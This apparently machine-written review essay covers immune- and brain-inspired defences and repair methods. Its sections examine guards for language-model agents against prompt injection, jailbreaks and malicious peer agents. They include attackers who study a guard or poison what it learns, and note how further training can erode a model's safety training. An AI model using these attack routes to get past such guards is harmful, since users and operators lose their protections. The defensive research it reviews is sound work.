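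Giving each computer a different view of the data also reduced a common-mode failure that extra detectors could not. The thresholds and second signals measurably reduced false alarms, although an engineer could have thought of a counter and a request for confirmation without studying immunology. Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, describe the core of LISYS as similar to a simple learning method that compares new cases with stored ones, and report that some immune-inspired additions dramatically improved its performance. Biology was a good source of ideas in such cases, but the evidence that they work comes from the tests.

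The immune analogy was weaker for repair than for detection. LISYS only raised alarms, and Hofmeyr and Forrest warned that responding automatically to a false alarm could cut off legitimate users, much as an autoimmune disease damages healthy tissue. IBM's system did remove viruses, but a laboratory outside the infected computer produced the cure, so the process was closer to maintenance than to self-repair.

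White identified the largest mismatch between immune systems and computers. The thymus can expose T cells to most of the proteins they must tolerate, while new programs, users and websites keep changing what is normal for a computer. Designers who apply immune ideas to language-model agents face the same problem, since an agent's normal behaviour can change with every task.

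## Immune-inspired defences for language-model agents

An agent that answers email or pays invoices has to read text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a related attack, a jailbreak, someone words a prompt so that a model does what its developers trained it to refuse. Both attacks consist of ordinary language, so a scanner has no foreign code to find. In 2025 and 2026, several groups drew on the immune system to design defences, and one drew on wound healing to design a method of repair.

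### Agents that keep track of one another

Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, designed a defence for groups of agents that work without a central supervisor. Each agent runs a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting. It turns every exchange with another agent into three numbers: a safe signal, a danger signal for odd behaviour such as nonsensical output, and a signal for known attack patterns. It adds these up over several exchanges to get totals S, D and P. Once there is enough evidence, it computes

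threat = (D + P − S)/(D + P + S)

with a weight on each total, omitted here. Totals of D = 5, P = 1 and S = 2 give a threat of 4/8, or 0.5. This is a version of the dendritic cell algorithm, and the sign of the result still depends only on a weighted sum.

The agent also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. Each assessment adds one unit of evidence, split between a "good" total and a "bad" total, with most going to "good" if the exchange looked safe and to "bad" if it looked dangerous. The trust score is the "good" total divided by all the evidence. When the agent plans, it penalises actions that involve a threatening partner with a low trust score. At intervals it also "gossips" by picking another agent at random and averaging their tables of trust scores. Warnings can then spread through the group without a central point.

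Darabi and colleagues tested the framework with ten language models on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. To create faults, they corrupted an agent's messages 20% of the time or replaced an agent with a clumsy or malicious one. With GPT-4o and corrupted messages, the group's performance fell by 4.8%, and it recovered 93.4% of that loss. The best of four other frameworks fell by 21.6% and recovered 19.3% of its loss.

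Those four frameworks are a weak standard of comparison because their designers built them for coordination, not to withstand faulty members. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), the source of the fault tests, provided a better standard in two remedies, letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector. In one system, the two together raised the score from 43.3 to 75.0 with a faulty agent and from 40.9 to 73.8 with corrupted messages. Darabi and colleagues used the tests but did not compare their framework with these remedies. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which treats bad behaviour as an infection that spreads between agents, includes a comparison with other guards made for groups of agents.

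Trust scores and gossip both helped the system resist a malicious agent. With one such agent in the group, the full system identified it in 94% of runs, and the agent took control of the group's decision in 1.5%. Without gossip these figures were 73% and 15.2%, and without any trust scores they were 18% and 65.4%. The threat score is the only immune-inspired part of the system, and none of the tests left it out, so its contribution is unknown.

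Some of the results are also suspiciously regular. The loss and recovery with one malicious agent are again exactly 4.8% and 93.4%, although corrupted messages are a different kind of fault. In a cooperative cooking game, nearly every baseline score with a faulty agent equals the fault-free score multiplied by a round number such as 0.6 or 0.7. Those scores may be estimates rather than measurements, so the recovery figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

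The design is slow to lower its trust in an agent that turns bad after a long good record, because old evidence never fades. After 100 good assessments, an agent needs about 100 equally bad ones before its trust falls to one half. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and plan to address it. They leave agents that conspire for future work. Gossip could help such agents, because a liar's table counts as much in the average as an honest agent's.

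### A memory for jailbreaks

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a guard modelled on immune memory. The guard passes each prompt through an open model and records the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. It retrieves the most similar records from past attacks and from past harmless prompts, averages each set, and labels the new prompt according to which average is closer. Then one agent drafts a reply, and a second judges whether the reply gives harmful help or refuses a reasonable request. The guard stores the outcome for later use.

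The guard's average score ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 across five open models and six kinds of jailbreak, compared with 0.52 to 0.75 for Llama Guard, a fixed detector from Meta. These test sets contained only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored a perfect 1. But the guard raised few false alarms in separate tests with harmless prompts.

Leng and colleagues also tested each stage alone on one of the models. Averaged over the six kinds of attack, the memory alone caught 50%, the two checking agents alone caught 71%, and the full system caught 70%. The memory raised detection of role-play attacks from 57% to 76% but reduced detection of encoded requests from 88% to 60%. Using a stronger model for the checking agents, without any memory, raised the average to 78%. On these figures, an ordinary check by a second model does as well as the full system, although Leng and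 colleagues call both stages indispensable. The memory did learn in another test, where accuracy rose over ten rounds of attacks but stayed flat when the guard could not store new cases.

The principle used here, that a defence should keep a record of what it has encountered, comes from immunology. The method, comparing a new case with stored ones, is a standard way to classify data and was also central to LISYS.

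### What an agent should treat as self

Forrest's virus detector could use the protected file as its definition of self. An agent has no comparable definition, because the right behaviour depends on the task and often on wishes the user never stated. Suppose a user asks an agent to handle requests for a report, and someone outside the company asks for a copy. Sending it fits the task and uses the expected tool, but one user might want to be asked first while another might not mind.

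Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, in effect treat the user's unstated limits as self and try to learn them from experience. A language model describes each passage that might influence the agent by what it wants done, how it tries to bring that about and how it affects the task. A stored "antibody" holds a description of the same kind, along with conditions, exceptions and a response. The guard rates how well the three features agree, from 0 to 1, and computes

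match = (average of the three ratings) × G

where G is the share of the conditions that hold, or 0 if any exception applies. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with three of four conditions met give 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If this reaches the antibody's threshold, the guard applies the stored response, such as removing the passage, blocking one recipient or asking the user. When the user reports an attack that got through unrecognised, the guard writes a new antibody. After a false alarm, it adds an exception, narrows the description or raises the threshold.

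Weng and colleagues compared their guard with four ordinary defences, including access limits and monitoring. The table shows results averaged over four models, first on AgentDojo, a widely used test, and then on a new test of unstated limits.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed | Unstated limits: attacks that succeed | Unstated limits: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
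| None | 37% | 61% | 89% | 91% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 6% | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Plan and rules fixed in advance | 3% | 51% | 92% | 87% |
| Trained detector | 0.5% | 21% | 90% | 91% |
| Second run without the user's task, for comparison | 2% | 45% | 4% | 4.5% |
| AgentAntibody | 4% | 68% | 3% | 95% |

On AgentDojo, ordinary defences blocked about as many attacks as the immune-inspired guard, but agents using them completed fewer tasks. Much of the difference comes from the guard's targeted response. When the researchers made the guard abandon the whole task after each match, one model's completion rate fell from 57.5% to 13.8%.

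The gap is far larger for unstated limits, but Weng and colleagues designed that test for the problem their guard addresses, and only their guard received feedback about the limits. The test has two agents, one for documents and one for payments, and each has just two kinds of limit. The payment agent, for example, should be careful with new payees and unusual amounts. The test supplies facts such as payment history, so a few lines of code could make the agent ask before it pays anyone new, but none of the baselines included such a rule.

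Another result suggests that written rules would be quite effective. Three volunteers wrote some antibodies from common security knowledge, without seeing any attacks. When a guard started with these, only 0.3% of attacks on unstated limits succeeded. A guard that started with none had to learn from the attacks, and it let through 35% of the first five, averaged over three sets of tests. After 80 attacks it held only 2.4 antibodies on average. The hard part seems to be finding out what the user wants, and a short written policy might record that as well as antibodies do.

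A version that stored the exact text of past attacks failed against every attack on unstated limits. This rules out a simple blacklist, but it doesn't rule out giving a language model past cases and asking whether a new one is similar, which is close to what AgentAntibody does.

### Wound healing and clean restarts

Saleh, Donta and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired Agentic Self-healing Framework for Resilient Distributed Computing Continuum Systems*, describe ReCiSt, a framework for repairing networks that link small devices to cloud computers. Its four stages are modelled on the phases of wound healing. First, an agent moves tasks away from a machine that has stopped responding, as clotting stops blood loss. In the second stage, which corresponds to inflammation, an agent diagnoses the fault by reading the machine's logs and drawing a graph of possible causes. In the third, which corresponds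 to the growth of new tissue, small agents propose explanations and remedies, and more agents join if the first proposals score badly. In the last, which corresponds to the strengthening of that tissue, ReCiSt stores the solution for other agents to use.

Saleh and colleagues tested it on stored logs from five systems, so the tests did not show a live machine recovering. The "self-healing" times, from 27 seconds to more than 20 minutes, are how long the agents took to complete the four phases. With one model, 32% of responses to the cloud logs were potentially harmful, meaning they might have slowed the system or strained its memory or processor. In one set of logs, failed logins counted as faults even when the system was correctly rejecting attackers who were guessing passwords.

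The researchers included no baseline because, they explained, similar approaches are scarce. But ordinary software can detect that a machine has stopped responding and move its work elsewhere without a language model, as ByteDance's training clusters do. Comparing ReCiSt with such software, plus a technician reading the logs, would have shown what the agents add. Wound healing gave ReCiSt a sensible order of work but mostly supplied names, since moving a task to a spare machine has little in common with growing tissue.

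Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), in *Self-Healing by design*, present a simpler method from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Their software periodically stops a program and restarts it from a clean copy, whether or not anything seems wrong. This removes malicious code from the program's memory even if nobody has detected it. However, the attacker could use the same flaw to get back in unless the restart also installs a corrected version, as Finner et al. suggest.

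They demonstrate this on OpPic, a vehicle-steering application inspired by naval radar and air traffic control. It has a main component that combines many sources of data and a backup that may use only one filtered source. This is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, since false data that mislead the main component may never reach the backup. Simple rules determine when each component is restarted. If the user is relying on the backup, for instance, the software treats this as a sign of trouble and postpones restarting the backup. Before restarting the main component, it shows a countdown that the user can delay. The paper reports no measurements.

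Routinely replacing parts without waiting for a diagnosis does have a parallel in the body's turnover of cells, but the mechanism is the restart from a clean copy that programmers already call rejuvenation. It works best for programs that keep no information between restarts. Restarting an agent would erase its memory of its user along with any malicious instruction in it, unless something could tell the two apart. Finner and colleagues also note that changing a system's mission would invalidate its set-up, because the rules for healthy behaviour are specific to that mission. This could be a problem for agents, which can get a new mission with every request.

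### When the defence does the damage

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, give false alarms a central place. Their six-layer design runs from secure hardware up to agents that share "vaccines". The paper proposes the design but reports no experiments, and many of its biological terms are new names for familiar measures. For example, "barrier immunity" means isolating programs and filtering inputs, and a vaccine can be a rule, a prompt or a small adjustment to a model's weights.

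The clearest borrowed principle comes from the thymus. Before release, a simulator tests each vaccine on examples of harmless agent behaviour and rejects it if it blocks too much. Shen and colleagues suggest a limit of 1% to 5% on the share of harmless actions blocked, which they call the Autoimmunity Rate. That limit is high for an agent that takes many steps. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of actions independently, a task of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one interruption, and at 5% the chance is over 99%.

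Sharing vaccines also means that one bad vaccine could reach every agent. Something similar happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that watches its customers' computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, a new detection rule checked a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The mismatch had existed for months, but earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input and so never read it. CrowdStrike's checking tool missed the problem because it also assumed 21 inputs.

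CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing every time they started, and technicians had to delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

The CrowdStrike outage was more like a contaminated batch of vaccine than an autoimmune attack, because it was a common-mode failure that reached millions of machines from one source. People often describe it as autoimmune, which is accurate in the sense that a defence harmed what it was protecting. But in autoimmune disease the immune system mistakes healthy tissue for a target, whereas CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed before it could classify anything as a threat. The term fits an April 2010 incident much better, in which an update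 to McAfee's antivirus software identified an essential Windows file as a virus and removed it, leaving many computers unusable.

The difference affects which precautions would help. Testing a new rule on harmless files could have caught McAfee's mistake. It would have caught CrowdStrike's only if the test ran the complete program, because the rule's decisions were not the problem. Shen and colleagues also want each vaccine to carry a signature that proves its origin, but a signature would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file, which was genuine. Releasing an update to a small group of machines first would have limited the damage in both cases. Engineers can think of this precaution without immunology, and CrowdStrike adopted it for such updates after the outage.

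### Attackers who study the defence

Microbes evolve ways around immunity through mutation and selection, but a human attacker can read the paper that describes a guard, build a copy and practise on it in private. Shen and colleagues compare the likely result to antibiotic resistance, because heavy use of a defence favours the attacks that survive it. Bacteria gain resistance through chance mutations or genes from other bacteria, whereas a person can redesign an attack deliberately and share it the same day.

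The published tests mostly leave out attackers who know about the guard. Weng and colleagues drew attacks at random from fixed sets, and Leng and colleagues used jailbreaks aimed at the protected models, not at the guard. Their detection rates therefore measure performance against attackers who don't know the guard exists.

Learning also exposes a guard to a new risk, because attackers can corrupt what it learns. If Leng's guard mistook an attack for a harmless prompt and stored it, the guard could become more likely to judge similar attacks harmless. To reduce this risk, it holds new cases in a temporary store and keeps only the clearest. Weng and colleagues check every change to an antibody against the event that prompted it, and remove names and addresses so that the guard learns the general pattern rather than one attacker's details.

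Forrest gave each computer its own random detectors so that defences would vary between machines. AgentAntibody has some of this variety because each user's library grows from that user's experience. But in the experiments, AgentAntibody's matching and the checking agents in Leng's guard both ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so wording that reliably misled that model could get past every copy of either guard. A rule in ordinary code that blocks payments to new recipients would still work, however persuasive the message was.

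## Neuroplasticity and networks that lose the ability to learn

AgentAntibody learns by adding to a library while its model's weights stay fixed. A brain learns by changing its own connections, and its recovery after a stroke makes it an attractive model for machines that have to work around damage. But neuroscientists disagree about how this recovery happens, and artificial networks that keep training can gradually become worse at learning.

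### How a brain changes

In Hebbian plasticity, the synapse connecting two nerve cells tends to strengthen when the cells are repeatedly active together. *Recovery after brain injury* (Nudo, 2013) describes a demonstration in monkeys' motor cortex, the region that sends commands for movement. The experimenters chose two sites a millimetre or two apart where electrical stimulation produced different movements. Whenever cells at the first site fired, the equipment stimulated the second site shortly afterwards. A few weeks later, stimulating the second site produced the first site's movement.

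Practice also changes the structure of nerve cells. New spines, the tiny outgrowths that carry many synapses, can appear within an hour of practising a skill. Repetition alone has less effect. The finger area of the motor cortex grew in monkeys that learned to pick food out of a well with room for only one or two fingers, but not in monkeys that took food from a well big enough for the whole hand.

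Hebbian change reinforces itself, since a stronger connection makes the two cells more likely to fire together again. Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by keeping each cell's activity within a working range. Cells become less sensitive when they are too active and more sensitive when they lose their usual input. Experience shapes the brain's circuits most easily during critical periods early in life. These periods end as inhibitory circuits and other mechanisms that limit change mature.

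Patients recover considerably in the weeks and months after a stroke, even without treatment. Nudo cautions that much of this recovery may be compensation, such as leaning the trunk forward to reach an object that the arm can no longer reach normally.

### Whether the cortex takes on new functions

Researchers map the motor cortex by applying a weak current at hundreds of points and noting which part of the body moves. In a classic experiment, Nudo's group destroyed part of the hand area in squirrel monkeys and began training them five days later. The monkeys regained their dexterity in three to four weeks. By then, the current moved fingers and wrists when applied at nearby points where it had previously moved only elbows and shoulders. According to the remapping view, surviving cortex had taken over the lost function. The review *Neuroregeneration and plasticity* proposes that plasticity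 after brain injury mainly takes this form.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that no such takeover occurs. To count as one, an area must receive a new input (or, in the motor cortex, produce a new output) and perform a computation it could not perform before, and the change must matter for behaviour. They cite an earlier experiment by Nudo's group in which monkeys without training also regained their dexterity, although the finger area around the injury shrank. Growth of that area is therefore not necessary for recovery. The trained monkeys recovered about twice as fast, but their larger finger area may simply be a result of the training.

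Makin and Krakauer's best evidence comes from two monkeys that recovered after losing the whole hand area of the primary motor cortex. Nine months after the injury, experimenters temporarily shut down what remained of that cortex, and the monkeys' movement did not get worse. Movement did get worse when the experimenters disabled the premotor areas, which had their own representation of the hand before the injury. Makin and Krakauer conclude that recovery strengthens existing pathways.

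The method of analysis can also make it look as if one finger has taken over another's area of the sensory cortex. Many maps assign each point in the sensory cortex to whichever finger activates it most. When researchers numbed one finger and mapped the other four, the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over its area. But data from before the numbing produced a statistically identical map when the researchers left that finger out of the analysis.

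The strongest evidence that one sense can take over another's cortex comes from newborn ferrets. Surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed patches that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. The ferrets could use the rewired cortex to detect light, and lost much of this ability when experimenters destroyed it. Makin and Krakauer reply that both kinds of cortex may be able to detect a signal, and that the test did not require the animals to distinguish angles. The surgery also created a connection that would never have formed naturally.

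In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before a planned amputation and for up to five years afterwards. When the participants tried to move their missing fingers, the brain activity closely resembled that of the original hand. A program trained on the scans from before the amputation could still tell the fingers apart, with 67% accuracy after five years in one participant and about 90% after shorter periods in the other two. Activity from the lips, which earlier studies had reported spreading into the hand area, stayed where it was. Despite the small number of participants, comparing the same people before and after amputation gives much better evidence than comparing amputees with other people. However, an amputation removes the cortex's input but leaves the cortex intact, so the scans do not directly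 show what happens after a stroke.

The dispute continues. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found altered finger maps in 21 patients with surgically repaired hand nerves. They think the regrowing fibres probably reached the wrong places, which would scramble the signals to the cortex but leave its circuits largely stable. They found no credible link between the altered maps and the patients' impairments. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys* still describes such changes as reorganisation, so the disagreement is partly about what that word means.

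Only weak evidence suggests that surviving tissue in adults can acquire an ability it lacked, so engineers can't cite the brain as proof that any healthy part of a machine could take over from any broken one. Makin and Krakauer's account is closer to degeneracy, because the overlapping abilities exist before the damage. Machines may still be able to do what the cortex can't, since designers can build them from interchangeable parts, but engineers have to test circuits that repair themselves by remapping to find out whether they are useful.

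### Learning each new task less well

Artificial networks also tend to learn most easily when they are new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed how far this ability can decline. They used 1,000 classes of images from ImageNet, a standard collection, to make a long series of tasks in which a network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was learning less well.

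On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions. The learning rate affected when the decline began, but none of the rates tested prevented it.

A second experiment added classes five at a time until a network had to distinguish 100. Because more classes make the task harder, the researchers compared the network with a fresh one trained on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it beyond 40 classes, and at 100 classes the older network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

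They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk by trial and error, using a standard algorithm called PPO. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The robot learned well until the first change, then did worse and worse. In another test with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps before it collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt. A robot's own behaviour determines what it experiences, so its training data change even if its surroundings don't.

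Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks:

- Many units became inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to its weights have no effect on the result, so training stops adjusting them.
- The weights kept growing. This may slow learning because a training step of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less.
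- The units' responses became less varied. More of them did nearly the same thing, which left fewer distinct features to build on.

These changes accompanied the decline but did not necessarily cause it. Methods that counteracted the changes did help, however. A penalty on large weights kept the image network learning well for at least 5,000 tasks.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the usual way to work out how each weight should change to reduce a network's errors. Training starts from small random weights, which give the units varied responses, but nothing renews this variety later. To renew it, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units.

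After each ordinary training step, the algorithm estimates how much every unit contributes to the next layer. It multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and updates a running average:

new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of |outgoing weights|)

Suppose a unit has a usefulness of 0.1, an output of 0.5, and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so its usefulness rises to 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.102.

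The algorithm then considers only units that have gone a minimum number of steps without a reset. At each step, it multiplies the number of these units by a tiny fraction and adds the result to a running count. When the count passes 1, it resets the least useful of these units and subtracts 1 from the count. With 512 units and a fraction of 1 in 100,000, it resets one unit about every 200 steps.

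A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The unit has no effect on later layers until training changes those zeros, so it can't disrupt what the network has already learned. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so without the minimum age the algorithm would immediately reset it again.

This method gave the best results on the image tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the simulated robot improving for all 50 million steps on unchanging ground. Without the penalty, the robot's results depended heavily on the exact settings.

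Dohare and colleagues compare the algorithm to variation and selection in evolution, and trace the idea to computer programs from 1959 onwards. LISYS used a similar principle when it replaced old detectors with new random ones. The algorithm doesn't copy a known process in the cortex.

### Tests since 2024

Later studies have found that the method helps less reliably. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then jammed one leg, moved the goal or made the floor slippery. The robot kept learning from each new experience. They compared ordinary learning, ordinary learning with resets (using a usefulness score adapted to their type of unit), and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer. The table shows average success over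 the 1.5 million steps after the change.

| Method | Jammed leg | Moved goal | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary learning | 75% | 18% | 10% |
| With continual backpropagation | 70% | 25% | 15% |
| With layer normalisation | 54% | 44% | 28% |

The resets helped with two of the changes but slightly hurt performance with the jammed leg. Layer normalisation did best on the same two changes, although Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation could make the loss of plasticity worse. The best method therefore seems to depend on the network and the task. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on its base algorithm in other simulated-movement tasks, and suggests that the main difficulty there was retaining what the network had learned.

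Experiments with sudden changes may also exaggerate the problem. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels. When the labels changed suddenly, accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each change was spread over 50 small stages, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. This is encouraging for systems that follow slow changes in language or taste, but physical faults such as a robot's broken leg are usually sudden. Liu and Mou suggest softening a sudden change by mixing old examples with new ones, which works only if there is time to retrain gradually.

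### Language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its prediction errors fell, and discarded it.

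Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it less well. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The changes were small. In the largest model, the error measure improved by just over 1.5% before the trend reversed. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language are not the only cause.

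The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins in a model with P weights:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, so the decline may already affect models in use if the formula holds well beyond the sizes tested.

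Some evidence comes from larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that too much general training can make a model perform worse after further training on a specific task. According to a summary by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the effect appeared in models with a billion weights after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, but not consistently in models with 7 billion weights. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a similar problem later in training, where models that had trained too long on example answers improved little when they then learned from rewards. Blending their weights with those of the original model and resetting selected units restored some of their ability to learn.

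The cause of this loss of learning ability is less clear in language models than in Dohare and colleagues' networks. One model with 106 million weights became worse at learning while its average weight was shrinking. In a smaller model, the decline continued after the share of inactive units stopped rising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not test it. In Liu and Mou's experiments, another method that resets inactive units did poorly on language tasks, possibly because units in these models rarely become completely inactive.

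### Keeping old skills

A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to learn new tasks. In catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, learning a new task ruins the network's performance on an earlier one. For example, a network might learn to recognise buses but lose the ability to recognise cats. Retraining on cats usually restores that ability, but it is less effective in a network that has lost plasticity. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the discovery of catastrophic forgetting to a 1989 study by McCloskey and Cohen.

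*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists three common defences against forgetting. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, distillation trains the updated model to imitate the old model's answers, and regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks.

A network with a single weight w shows why such a penalty has a cost. Suppose the old task works best at w = 0, with error w², and the new one at w = 1, with error (1 − w)². If the penalty on departing from the old value is λw², training minimises

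(1 − w)² + λw²

which gives w = 1/(1 + λ). With no penalty, w moves to 1, and the network learns the new task perfectly but has an error of 1 on the old one. If λ is 1, both errors are 0.25. If λ is 9, the old error is only 0.01, but the new one is 0.81. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Large networks can partly escape it by using different weights for different tasks. Freezing some layers completely prevents forgetting in those layers, but *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) notes that it also greatly limits new learning.

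Continual backpropagation does not solve this dilemma, and its usefulness score could make forgetting worse. A unit essential for recognising cats may be idle during long training on vehicles, and the algorithm could then reset it. Dohare and colleagues' image experiments would not have revealed this, because the first tested only the current pair of classes and the second kept training on all the old ones. Replaying stored examples may help with both forgetting and loss of plasticity. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found that a simplified Transformer, the type of network behind language models, did not lose plasticity on a small task when it could draw on stored examples, but a simpler network did not benefit from them.

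### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers can test a model with fixed weights before release and know that users will get the same weights. If the model keeps learning, those test results gradually go out of date. Vitchutripop and colleagues tested their robot every 10,000 steps while it was adapting. With the jammed leg, its success rate changed by an average of 6.7 percentage points between tests, with or without resets. With the moved goal, resets raised the average change from 4.6 to 6.6 points. Part of this change came from the robot recovering, but the robot that used resets also lost the most performance before anything had gone wrong. On another task, a robot arm adapted to a new goal and reached a success rate of 78%, then slowly declined to about 20%, so a test at its peak would have greatly overstated its final performance.

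In language models, further training can also weaken the safety training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how this damage can accumulate over successive updates. Measuring the damage takes a lot of computation because it requires testing many slightly altered versions of the model, so the paper instead tries to filter out the training examples that do the most harm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that the usual defences against forgetting offer no guarantees, and looks for updates whose effects developers can bound mathematically.

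*Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that safety training must continue as rules and expectations change and developers discover new failures. It proposes penalising the model for departing from behaviour its developers have already approved. A strong penalty makes the model more predictable but also makes newly discovered faults harder to correct.

Developers can undo a bad update by returning to a checkpoint, but the model then loses whatever it has learned since. Many agents avoid this problem by storing what they learn as text or reusable programs instead of changing their weights, as *Always-On Agents* describes. An operator can inspect and delete a stored note much more easily than a change spread over billions of weights, though a misleading note can still change what the agent does. Some language models can also partly compensate for a missing component without any learning, so a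 model with fixed weights can still adapt to some damage.

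## Language models with parts removed

The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, destroyed parts of their cortex and tested how much they remembered. Their memory loss seemed to depend mainly on how much tissue he removed, not where. He concluded that memory is spread across the cortex, and that intact parts can carry on the work of damaged ones. Later research found more specialisation than he allowed for, but neuroscientists still learn what a brain region does partly by studying animals and patients that have lost it.

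In ablation experiments, researchers delete or silence part of a trained language model and, without retraining it, observe what changes. A network is much easier to study this way than a brain. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect*, researchers know all its connections, can read every internal value at once and can intervene as often as they like.

### The Hydra effect

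A language model typically has dozens of layers, each with two parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

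McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They disabled one layer's attention part at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured two effects on the score of the token the model had ranked highest. The direct effect is how much the score would change if every other part kept its usual output. The total effect is how much it changes when the outputs of later layers can change too.

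The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should disrupt others. It was usually smaller. This invented example shows how that can happen:

| Contribution to the score for "baseball" | Intact model | One attention layer silenced |
|---|---|---|
| The silenced attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −1.0 | −0.2 |
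| Everything else | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The direct effect is a loss of 2.0, but the total effect is a loss of only 0.6. Later layers make up the other 1.4, or 70%, which is about the share McGrath and colleagues found in the model's middle layers. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, the odds of "baseball" against any one of them fall by a factor of e⁰·⁶, or 1.8. Without compensation, they would fall by a factor of e², or 7.4.

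Two reactions contribute to the 1.4. First, a later attention layer adds more than usual to the leading token's score, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Second, late feed-forward layers tend to lower that score, and they lower it less when the layer that promoted the token is silenced. The second reaction mattered more when the silenced layer was deeper in the model. When the researchers silenced attention in layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers.

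### Where the compensation comes from

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, silenced one head at a time in several model families as they processed ordinary text. On average, later parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. For some heads, a head's direct effect hardly predicted how much the score would change when it was silenced.

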